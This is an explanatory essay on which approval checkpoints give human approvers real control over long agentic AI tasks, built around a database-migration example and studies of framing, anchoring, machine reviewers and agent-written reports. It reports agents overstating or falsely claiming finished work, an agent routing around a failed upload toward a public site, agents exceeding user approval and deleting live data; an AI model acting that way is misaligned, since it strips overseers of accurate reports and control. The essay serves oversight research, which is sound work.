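# Which checkpoints in long agentic tasks give human approvers real control

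## What an approval checkpoint is and what counts as real control

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. A person describes the goal and the agent works out the steps. It reads some files, runs a command and uses the result to choose its next step, sometimes continuing for hours or days. An approval checkpoint is a point at which the agent stops until a person, the approver, accepts, rejects or changes what it proposes. Some approvals change what happens next, while others only confirm what the agent has already settled. Both kinds look the same to an observer, who sees someone read a screen and click a button.

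A company might ask an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent first finds out which tables the old database holds and which programs use them. Then it writes a plan. Next, it builds the new database and the scripts that copy the records across, and rehearses the move on a duplicate. It then switches the company's programs to the new database, and two weeks later it deletes the old copy of the records. Each of these stages is a phase, and each phase produces something that the next one builds on.

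Suppose the agent makes one mistake early on. During its investigation, it misses a program that sends out invoices once a month, so it concludes that nothing uses the table of payment terms and leaves that table out of the move. The rehearsal goes well because the invoicing program doesn't run that week, and the deletion then destroys the only copy of the payment terms.

Real agents have done comparable damage. In July 2025, an agent from Replit deleted a live production database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) traces the deletion to a configuration that let the agent write to live data during a development task.

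Wang and colleagues give two reasons why permissions cannot all be settled before an agent starts. First, the agent comes upon new sub-goals as it works and the world around it changes, so nobody can list in advance everything it will need to do. Second, many permissions depend on what an action means in context. Whether an agent can safely delete all the temporary files in a folder, for example, depends on how the folder's owners work, which a list of forbidden commands cannot capture. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing before release doesn't solve the problem either, because developers build agents to handle situations that nobody has spelled out. Of the 21 production systems that Wang and colleagues examined, 15 therefore ask for permission while they work.

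The person who answers an approval request is often the user, who has to supervise the task while also wanting it finished. According to Mitchell and colleagues, answering well means anticipating unintended outcomes while keeping track of the agent's plan and what it has already done. Approval requests also require the user to stay nearby. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for a long time asked by default before running a command or modifying a file, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away. Since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several subscription plans have used a model instead of a human approver to allow or block each action. Where to keep a person is therefore a design decision,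 and it helps to be clear about what that person could be approving.

### Four kinds of checkpoint

During the migration, the agent might stop to get approval for its plan, a single action, a phase's finished work, or a step that is hard to undo. A request to approve a single action, such as running one command or sending one file, is called a permission prompt. At any of these stops, the approver can in principle accept, reject, amend or ask questions, but the effect of each answer depends on what is being approved.

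| The agent stops for approval of | If the approver rejects | An amendment | A question worth asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| the plan for the migration | the agent plans again, or the company drops the move | "Move the payment terms as well" | Over what period did you check which programs use each table? |
| a single action, such as a command that changes access rights | the agent looks for another way to get the same thing done | "Read access only" | Why does this command need administrator rights? |
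| the finished rehearsal | the agent repeats some or all of the phase | "Run it again with the month-end programs switched on" | Can I see fifty records that I pick myself? |
| deletion of the old copy | the old copy stays where it is | "Make a backup first and wait ninety days" | Which tables exist only in the old copy? |

Actual interfaces often offer less than this. A permission prompt may have little beyond yes, no, and an "always allow" button that approves future requests in advance.

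The kinds also overlap, since the first three are defined by what the approver looks at and the last by what follows the approval. Deleting the old copy is hard to undo whether the agent presents it as a final decision or as one more command after forty harmless ones. The switchover is easy to reverse for the first hour but not after a day, because the new orders exist only in the new database.

### When an approver has real control

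An approver has real control at a checkpoint if their judgment would have changed the outcome had the proposal been wrong or unwanted. A wrong proposal fails at its own purpose, as the plan without the payment terms does. An unwanted proposal would work as described, but the people it affects would not choose it. For example, the agent might schedule the switchover for Saturday morning, when the company does most of its business, a fact that may not appear in any file the agent has read.

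Under this definition, an approver who accepts a sound plan can have full control over it, because control depends on what would have happened if the plan had been unsound. The power to say no is not enough. An approver who could have refused but would have clicked "accept" whatever the screen showed was rubber-stamping, which means approving without a review that could have led to a different answer.

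The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses both of these ideas of control in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*. Its general rule treats a decision about a person as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act sets a lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as entirely automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so a working approval button would be enough.

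The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out the stricter standard in a report on recruitment of March 31, 2026, for which it engaged with over 30 employers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the test is whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. In one of its cases, a manager sees candidates with a red, amber or green score, reads the green candidates' answers, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked "reject" each time. The manager exercised control only over the decisions that got a proper review. Similarly, an approver who studies the agent's changes to the customer table but skims the rest has real control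 only over the changes to that table.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on philosophy, psychology, law and computer science to explain what the counterfactual requires. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that the first three together make an overseer morally responsible. If they are right, a company cannot fairly blame an approver for a bad outcome when it gave that approver little more than a button.

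The approver has to see the problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) splits this into information being available, the overseer detecting it, and the overseer interpreting it correctly. The approver could fail to catch the missing payment terms at any of these points. The plan may list only the tables the agent intends to move, so the missing one appears nowhere. The agent may list it among two hundred skipped tables on a page the approver scrolls past. Or the approver may read the name and mistake the table for a leftover from an earlier system.

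The approver must also have a workable alternative. If the company's lease on the old server runs out at midnight, refusing the switchover leaves it without a database, and the approver will accept almost any plan. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on people overseeing drones. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than participants who had one. These perceptions suggest that people notice when their consent is a formality, but they don't show that having a choice prevents crashes.

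Approvers also need time to check what they are approving. Finding out what uses a database table may take an afternoon, but people give a prompt only seconds when it interrupts other work. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

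Finally, the refusal must take effect. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that only seems to influence the system a "pseudo-option", such as a broken stop button or a setting in which the overseer's actions have no effect by default. An agent's overseer may also refuse too late, when the agent has already taken the action or has done so much on the assumption of approval that a refusal changes little. Or the agent may reach the same result another way. Anthropic reports that an agent working there failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the machine reviewer blocked it. Nobody had refused that agent anything, but an agent that treats a refusal as one more obstacle could do the same. Refusing a command therefore has to rule out other ways of achieving its intended result.

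The approver must also want to catch bad proposals, which is Sterz and colleagues' condition about intentions. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, another of EDPS's cases, issued debt notices to welfare recipients by matching income data automatically. Staff had the power and the understanding to stop a wrong notice, but management set volume targets, and many staff processed notices without a proper review.

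In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and doubts the whole approach. Seven require oversight to be "meaningful", but none of the seven defines the word or gives a standard for telling meaningful oversight from rubber-stamping. The counterfactual can supply such a standard. Green's other objection is harder to meet. People who override algorithms tend to do it badly, so a human who changes the outcome may make it worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions, for instance, often overrule recommendations to release defendants, which raises detention rates.

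It is uncertain how far this carries over to agents. A risk score predicts what a person will do, which a judge cannot look up, whereas an approver can check whether a table is missing. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County in the United States, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Still, the objection means that any measure of control has to count the good proposals an approver stops as well as the bad ones.

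### Why the approval rate cannot settle the matter

The approval rate, the share of all proposals that the approver accepts, is the easiest figure to collect at a checkpoint, but it is a very weak measure of control. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad, meaning wrong or unwanted. One reviewer reads them and rejects 25, of which 15 are bad and 10 are good. A second reviewer rejects 25 at random. A third rejects everything.

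| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Bad proposals stopped, of 20 | 15 | 0.5 on average | 20 |
| Good proposals stopped, of 980 | 10 | 24.5 on average | 980 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 2.5% | 100% |
| False rejection rate | 1.0% | 2.5% | 100% |

The catch rate is the share of bad proposals that the approver stops or corrects, and the false rejection rate is the share of good proposals that the approver stops. The careful reviewer lets 5 bad proposals through and the random reviewer lets 19 or 20 through, but a manager who looked only at approval rates could not tell them apart.

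An approval rate puts a ceiling on the share of bad proposals an approver has caught. Catching one means rejecting or amending it, so the catch rate is at most the share of proposals not approved unchanged, divided by the share that are bad. If 2% of proposals are bad, a 97.5% approval rate gives 2.5/2, which is above 1 and rules nothing out, while a 99.5% rate gives 0.5/2, so the approver catches at most a quarter of the bad proposals. A very high approval rate can therefore show that a checkpoint is failing, but only if the share of bad proposals is known, and no approval rate can show that a checkpoint works. Anthropic infers from a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts that many users click through reflexively, which may well be right but needs other evidence. Similarly, ICO guidance, as summarised by the law firm blog Data Protection Report (2019), said monitoring should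 flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system *and* cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

The catch rate comes much closer to the definition of real control, because it measures how often the approver gave the answer that mattered when a proposal was bad. On its own, it misleads in the opposite direction, because an approver who rejects everything scores 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, says that scoring only hits "rewards suspicion".

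Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to overseers. The theory separates how well a person can tell bad from good from how ready that person is to reject. Sensitivity, written d′, is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where H is the catch rate, F is the false rejection rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a distance along the bell curve in standard deviations. For the careful reviewer d′ is 0.67 + 2.32, or about 3. For the random reviewer the two rates are equal and d′ is zero: the occasional lucky catch owes nothing to judgment. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% make the formula break down, but the reviewer who rejects everything plainly doesn't discriminate either.

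The other quantity is the criterion, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, describes as where the overseer draws the line between flawed and sound work. The right place for that line depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the approver wrongly holds up the deletion of the old database, the company pays for a few more weeks of storage. If the approver wrongly allows it, the payment terms are gone. An approver who is equally good at spotting errors in both tasks should therefore need much less evidence to refuse the deletion than to send back a routine edit to a copying script.

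## How the agent's proposal limits the approver's choice

An approver can judge only what is on the screen, and in the database migration the agent decides what goes there. It has read the old database, it picks the tables to move, and it writes the request. Framing is the agent's selection and wording of the options, facts and assumptions it presents to the approver. It can settle the outcome before the approver reads the request. Economists studied the same arrangement among people long before AI agents existed, and two of their models show how one person can decide the outcome even though another holds a veto.

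### When the approver knows less than the proposer

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior has formal authority and a human subordinate, called the "agent", looks for projects. The projects look alike until someone investigates them, and some would do serious damage, so neither party would pick one at random.

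The superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. If the superior is informed, she chooses her favourite project. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite and she accepts, because it is worth something to her on average, whereas a project she picked without information might be a disaster. If neither is informed, no project is chosen.

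Suppose the approver is informed 20% of the time and the agent 90% of the time, independently of each other. The approver's judgment decides 20% of cases. The agent's judgment decides the cases where only the agent is informed, which are 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The remaining 8% produce no project. The approver could overrule the agent every time, yet the agent controls more than three times as many outcomes.

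What this costs her depends on how well his favourite project suits her. Aghion and Tirole write α for the share of her best possible profit, B, that she can expect when his favourite goes ahead. Leaving out the cost of investigating, her expected profit is

$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

She gets 0.56B when α is 0.5 and about 0.88B when α is 0.95, but he has the same amount of control in both cases. A company whose agent usually chooses well can therefore get good results from a checkpoint where the approver decides very little.

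The formula also shows why she might stop checking. The benefit of raising E is (1 − αe)B, which is 0.55B per unit when α is 0.5 but only 0.145B when α is 0.95. The better the subordinate's proposals, the less she gains from learning enough to judge them. A superior with many subordinates or a close deadline also gives each project only a cursory look. Getting involved late has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole remark that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they first get involved when they receive the finished document.

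An approver who doesn't know enough to choose the best option can still have real control over the worst outcome. As a footnote in the paper explains, an uninformed superior who knows that one of the projects would lose her money can refuse everything until the subordinate rules that project out with hard information, meaning evidence she can verify. In the migration, an approver who understands nothing about databases could refuse the final deletion until the agent produces a list of every table that exists only in the old copy, generated by a query that a colleague can rerun.

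In the original model, checking also discourages the subordinate, who puts less effort into finding good projects the more often his superior overrules him. An AI agent has no obvious reason to investigate less thoroughly when its approver reads carefully, so this argument for a hands-off superior seems weak here.

### When the only alternative is worse

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes voters who know exactly what each option would bring them and still end up with something they don't want. A single body, such as a school board, proposes a budget, which the voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback fixed by law applies. The proposer wants the largest budget it can get.

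The logic is easiest to see with one approver. Put all the options on a line with the approver's ideal at 0, and assume that the approver accepts anything at least as close to 0 as the fallback. If the fallback is −10, everything from −10 to 10 passes. A proposer whose ideal is 8 simply proposes 8 and gets it. If the fallback is −3, the approver rejects anything above 3, so the proposer has to settle for 3. In general, a proposer with a positive ideal p facing a fallback q gets

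$$\min(p, |q|).$$

The approver would have preferred 0 in every case, but nobody offered it.

In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the state of the old one. Romer and Rosenthal also reach a result they call seemingly perverse, that most voters can be better off if the proposer may levy some taxes without approval than if it needs approval for every tax. When every tax needs approval, a "no" leaves the community with no service at all, so voters will accept almost any budget to avoid it. Adding approval rights can therefore reduce control if the only effect is to make the consequences of refusal worse.

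Suppose the agent in the migration asks to switch over on Saturday morning, the company's busiest time, and the lease on the old server ends that night. Sunday night would be far better, but the approver can't risk having no system after the lease ends, so they approve Saturday. If the company had extended the lease by a month, the old system would keep running after a refusal, and the approver could hold out for Sunday. This better fallback would give the approver more control even if nobody understood the agent's plan any better.

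An agent can change the fallback just by working, even without planning to, whereas Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer cannot change it. By the time the agent asks for approval of the new table layout, it may have rewritten forty programs to match. A refusal then throws that work away or leaves the company with half its programs pointing at the wrong database. Keeping the old versions of the programs runnable until the approver answers would preserve the original fallback.

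The other remedy is to let the approver amend the proposal. An approver who can change it to 0 gets 0 whatever the fallback is, provided the agent carries out the amended version. "Switch over on Sunday night" is one such amendment. But the approver has to notice that something needs changing.

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested what people do when an assistant's draft differs from what they asked for. The 360 participants worked with a scripted assistant on a fictional investment. They wrote a letter supporting it, learned that the lead investor had pulled money out, decided to withdraw, and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment and didn't point out the difference. They could send it, request changes or hold it. Forty-five sent the suspension, 8 sent nothing, and 7 sent a cancellation. In the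 group whose assistant wrote the letter they had asked for, 53 of 60 sent it.

Requesting changes helped only if the participant named the problem. A request to announce the exit produced the right letter, but a request about tone only tightened the wording of the wrong one. Of the 45 who sent the suspension, 11 said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel. The other 34 said that they wanted to suspend, but Yang asked only after the letter had gone, so their answers can't show whether they changed their minds before sending it or accepted the decision because they had already made it.

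The script was a deliberate trap, but live models also alter drafts without being asked. Yang gave six models a conversation history that conflicted with the user's latest instruction. The models delivered 197 drafts, and 71 contained changes that the user hadn't requested. Most of these changes softened the message without reversing its decision.

### Options and assumptions that stay out of sight

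Participants in Yang's experiment could at least compare the letter with their own instruction. In a long task, the user often has no instruction to compare the result with, because the agent had to fill in details the user never thought about. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) imagine a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The teacher checks the agent's price against the website and the budget, then approves the purchase. The aquarium adds a surcharge at the door because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The price was correct for the request as written, so the teacher's careful check did not reveal that assumption.

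Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured how strongly people hold on to the one path an agent shows them. They used two research questions on which defensible analyses of the same data disagree, even about the direction of the effect. One was whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Forty-eight people with some statistics training gave estimates before and after seeing AI-generated results. For one question they saw a single analysis, chosen because its result was extreme. For the other they saw three or nine analyses side by side.

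The measure was the weight of advice,

$$\frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{displayed result} - \text{initial estimate}},$$

which is 0 for someone who ignores the result and 1 for someone who adopts it. Showing several analyses lowered the weight on an extreme result by 0.28. It also took people about 138 seconds longer. When asked what they would try next, only six participants named a specific alternative variable or model, and ten more wanted to change the variables or models but didn't say how. These were people who knew some statistics and had been looking at the analysis for minutes. An approver who gets a plan between two meetings is unlikely to do better.

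The payment terms are missing because of an assumption of this kind. The agent treats a table as unused if no program touched it during the investigation, and the plan includes the conclusion ("200 unused tables, skipped") but not the rule behind it. The agent could show how the list changes if it looks at one week, one month or one year of activity, which would help approvers more than thinking harder about the number 200. The payment terms table would be one of the few that drop off the list as the period gets longer, and anyone who works with invoices would recognise its name.

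An approver's preference for short answers can make such gaps worse. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models 100 questions about everyday decisions, each with facts about the user that created a risk. Between 4% and 16% of each model's answers left out something critical. When Cahyono added a line to the assistant's memory saying that the user prefers short, simple answers, the share rose for every model, from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna and from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers did not indicate that anything was missing. On questions that depended on the user's priorities, such as which type of life insurance to buy, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers. It almost never did so without the added line.

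These figures come from answers to questions, so they don't transfer directly to plans and approval requests. Still, if a manager once told the migration agent to keep its requests short, that instruction may be why its plans omit the list of skipped tables. A short answer can still include essential information. In one scenario about where to run a generator, Gemini fitted the essential safety warning into a 23-word answer. Four of the five models restored more of the missing content when they first listed what any user must know and then adapted the answer to the specific user.

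### Defaults and anchors

Even when approvers see the alternatives, the agent's suggestion can still influence them, because people tend to adjust from the first figure they see instead of starting afresh. Psychologists call this anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimate did, and it had more influence when time was short. Their accuracy improved overall, so this influence did harm only where the AI was wrong.

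In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the proposal's effect on people's choices more directly by varying the proposal at random. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension across eleven products, then showed each either an aggressive or a conservative AI-written portfolio. About 37% of the difference between the two portfolios carried over into people's final choices. Adding a short rationale had no detectable effect.

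The advice in Choi's study came from 2024 models, and the participants had already committed to a portfolio of their own. Most approvers see the agent's plan before they have formed their own. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI's decision more often when they saw it before making their own, so 37% may well be an underestimate for approvers. Approvers would be closer to the position of Choi's participants if they wrote down two or three expectations before opening the plan, such as "everything to do with billing must survive".

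Defaults add to this pull by making one answer easier to choose than the others. In two well-known experiments, which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tried to repeat with simulated people, more participants ended up as organ donors or green-energy customers when that was the preset choice than when they had to opt in.

Some agents have defaults written into their instructions. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a coding agent's rules for asking the user questions. The agent puts the option it recommends first and adds "(Recommended)" to the label. If a choice has a conventional default, the agent picks the obvious option without asking, mentions it and carries on. Both rules are sensible for choosing between two code libraries, but in the migration the first would put "Retire unused tables (Recommended)" above "Keep all tables". Under the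 second, the agent might never ask the approver how long it should watch for activity. *Morae* (2025) describes a more careful design for agents that operate apps and websites. The agent tells the user about any value already filled in on a form, explains what accepting it would mean, and asks for confirmation if the user's request left the matter open.

A button that accepts everything is the easiest default to follow. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal, four sound and four flawed. When the page offered to accept all eight at once, 20 of 62 students did so. Splitting the list into eight separate decisions made little difference, as 20 of 65 students still accepted every one. Requiring a written reason for each decision did help, reducing acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%, while acceptance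 of sound ones was 81% without reasons and 86% with them. Calculated from these averages, the sensitivity index d′ rises from about 0.5 to about 1.3, so the students became better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, not just more willing to refuse. But many of the reasons they wrote for accepting flawed suggestions were as thin as "it's reasonable".

### Hiding the agent's words from the reviewer

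One way to keep the agent's account from swaying the reviewer is to remove the account. Anthropic tried this in March 2026 with the machine reviewer that allows or blocks Claude Code's actions. Machine reviewers need this protection too, because AI models respond to presentation much as people do. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that more reasoning made AI agents much less likely to accept a default but more likely to follow social influence.

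Anthropic gives its reviewer the user's messages and the bare commands that the agent wants to run, but not the agent's own prose or the results of earlier commands. A version that included both did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user would have approved. Anthropic attributes this to the shorter transcript being easier to read and leaving less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. It was particularly worried about rationalisations, such as an agent writing that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier.

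Anthropic doesn't say how large the drop was, and the published test set has only 52 real cases. The fuller version added both prose and command results, so the drop might have come from the agent's persuasive prose, the results or the extra length. In a third version, the reviewer saw only the commands, without even the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A reviewer needs to know what the user wanted more than it needs the agent's reasons.

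Human approvers could use part of this approach by reading the original request and the proposed action before the agent's explanation. The explanation is still useful, because most people can't get much from a raw migration script. Hiding it also doesn't help reviewers notice what the agent left out. The agent never issues a command to move the payment terms, so a reviewer who sees only commands has nothing to object to until the deletion command, which names the whole database and doesn't mention the payment terms.

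### An agent without rival aims

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate wants a project that benefits him, and in Romer and Rosenthal's, the proposer wants a bigger budget. An AI agent may have no such competing goal. Anthropic describes an agent that was told to "cancel my job", searched the computing cluster, and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have been someone else's. Nothing in that episode suggests the agent had a competing goal. *Choice via AI* (2026) formally models this sort of failure, in which the AI recommends an option but may have misunderstood which options the person is choosing from.

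The arithmetic of both models is the same whether the agent is selfish or has misunderstood. α measures only how much the superior gets when the other party's choice goes ahead, and a misunderstanding lowers it just as selfishness does. In the take-it-or-leave-it model, an agent that sincerely believes the right answer is 8 will propose 8, and the approver will accept it if the fallback is bad. Romer and Rosenthal acknowledge that a school superintendent may sincerely believe in the larger budget.

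An approver can learn more by questioning an agent that is merely mistaken than one with aims of its own. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's has reason to keep information from her, because she might use it to overrule him. A mistaken agent has no such reason. Yang's results are consistent with this. When the user explicitly asked for the model's view, 268 of 270 responses gave a substantive position based on the earlier conversation, even though some of the same models had been quietly adjusting drafts. It is therefore worth asking an agent "What did you assume that I didn't tell you?", although it can't report an assumption it hasn't recognised as one. If an agent did have aims of its own, its answer would be much less useful, and the approver would need evidence that someone else can verify.

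Narrowing the options also helps the approver. Romer and Rosenthal note that when one party controls the agenda, a decision is always reached, and reaching it seems to take little effort. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) models a shopping assistant that tries to help but doesn't know the customer's tastes. A longer list is more likely to contain something the customer loves, but it takes longer to search, so the longest list is rarely the best. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise found no clear gain from showing nine analyses instead of three.

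If showing alternatives added 138 seconds each time, as it did in that experiment, showing them for each of the 200 skipped tables would add more than seven and a half hours. The agent has to choose what to leave out, but an approver can get more control over that choice by setting a rule in advance. For the migration, the rule might be that the agent shows alternatives wherever a different assumption would change which data the company deletes, and uses its own judgment about everything else.

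## What agent-written summaries show and leave out

Setting a rule in advance helps only if the approver can find out whether the agent followed it. In a task that lasts for days, almost everything an approver knows about the work comes from the agent's own reports.

### What reaches the approver

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works through a web browser, produces a typical record of its work. It first outlines its plan. As it works, it adds a line of text for each action, groups these lines under short summaries, and saves screenshots at intervals. It ends with a final answer. A record of an agent's steps, with or without the agent's commentary, is called a trace. Layouts vary between agents. Of the nine that Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried for *When Should Users Check?*, four link each step to a screenshot, three combine the activity log and screenshots in one view with a slider,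 and two only replay the screenshots.

Developers who use coding agents often rely only on the agent's closing message or the description it attaches to a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project.

An agent's account of its work can fail an approver by being false, by leaving out what matters, or by being too long to use. The migration agent's report would be false if it said that all the company's programs ran on the new database in rehearsal when two of them had crashed. The plan's line about 200 unused tables is true by the agent's own rule, but it leaves out that rule. The agent's full log would include the payment terms table, but perhaps on line 9,000, where an approver could easily miss it. Fixing one fault can make another worse, since a shorter summary is easier to read but leaves out more.

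All three faults appeared in the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI on three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the participants and the agent together got 1 of 9 attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 when collecting every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and 10 of 12 when comparing annual aquarium passes with day tickets.

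In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the section with the appetisers, and its list of recipes didn't show that any were missing. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, and several focused on the final result instead.

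### How often agents misreport their work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and checked each claim against the record of what the agent had done. They called a claim unfaithful if it contradicted the record or went beyond what the record could support. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

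Yang and colleagues analysed a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were faulty after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. This set contains only problems that a user noticed, so the mix of problems may be different among those that nobody caught.

Many of these claims were backed by real work and evidence. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to a different place from the one the user's pull request drew on. Another uploaded a fix and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check, though genuine, had run on the previous version. A third agent had to make sure that a database kept the same indexes whether its tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but its code stopped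 early for tables that already had a certain kind of key, without checking their indexes. In all three cases, an approver who asked whether the checks had passed would have got a truthful yes. It would have been better to ask what each check covered and which version it ran on.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured a simpler kind of false claim, about whether the agent had looked at the files it was asked to review. They gave twelve models five review jobs, such as a security audit, and planted defects in the files. All the files fitted within each model's working memory, and seeing one distinctive line of a file was enough to get credit for the whole file. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in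 another 28% it didn't disclose the gap.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their reports are safer to act on because the reader knows that defects may remain. An approver who sends back every report that admits a gap and accepts those that look complete could let through the more dangerous reports.

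These rates don't describe ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding on purpose after simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The models they tested, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, also have successors by now. But every job was feasible and the instructions were neutral, so the experiment does show that an agent can misreport even when the task is possible and nobody has pressured it.

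### What a true report leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured omission across 5,851 coding sessions with 356,000 recorded actions. An agent's final report referred to about one action in eleven. A model given only the report and asked to reconstruct what kinds of action the agent had taken recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Omission isn't a fault in itself, because a report that mentioned every file the agent opened would be useless. But the share was about the same whether or not a session later needed human correction, so an approver can't treat a sparse report as a warning sign.

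What the agent keeps in the report matters more. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared three records: the plan P that the agent stated, the log L of what it did, and the report R. They reduced each to a sequence of six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running programs. Write C(R, P) for the share of the report's steps that appear in the plan in the same order, and C(R, L) for the share that appear in the log. Their index is

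$$C(R,P) - C(R,L),$$

which is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the work.

Suppose the migration agent plans to read the old tables, write the copying scripts and run the month-end programs, but never runs the programs. If its report lists all three steps, C(R, P) is 1 and C(R, L) is 2/3, so the index is 1/3. Across the real sessions, reports moved towards the plan as the work departed from it, but they didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work.

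Six types of action are too coarse to prove any single claim false, since running the wrong program counts the same as running the right one. The result is still a problem for approvers who have already accepted a plan. They would naturally compare the final report with that plan, but the two may match most closely when the agent has departed from it. Comparing the plan with the log avoids this.

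### Why some studies find few mismatches

Descriptions of pull requests look much more reliable in some studies. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, by Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), covers 23,247 pull requests from five agents and flags only 1.7% of the descriptions as highly inconsistent with the code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that agents' descriptions match the meaning of the code changes about as closely as humans' do, with average similarity scores of 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for humans.

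These methods look for a different sort of mismatch. Gong and colleagues scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. In a sample they checked by hand, the score missed nearly half of the misaligned descriptions. A similarity score mostly reflects whether two texts are about the same subject. "I copied every table in use" and "I copied every table in use except payment terms" would probably score almost the same against the migration scripts, even though the company would lose records if that table were left out.

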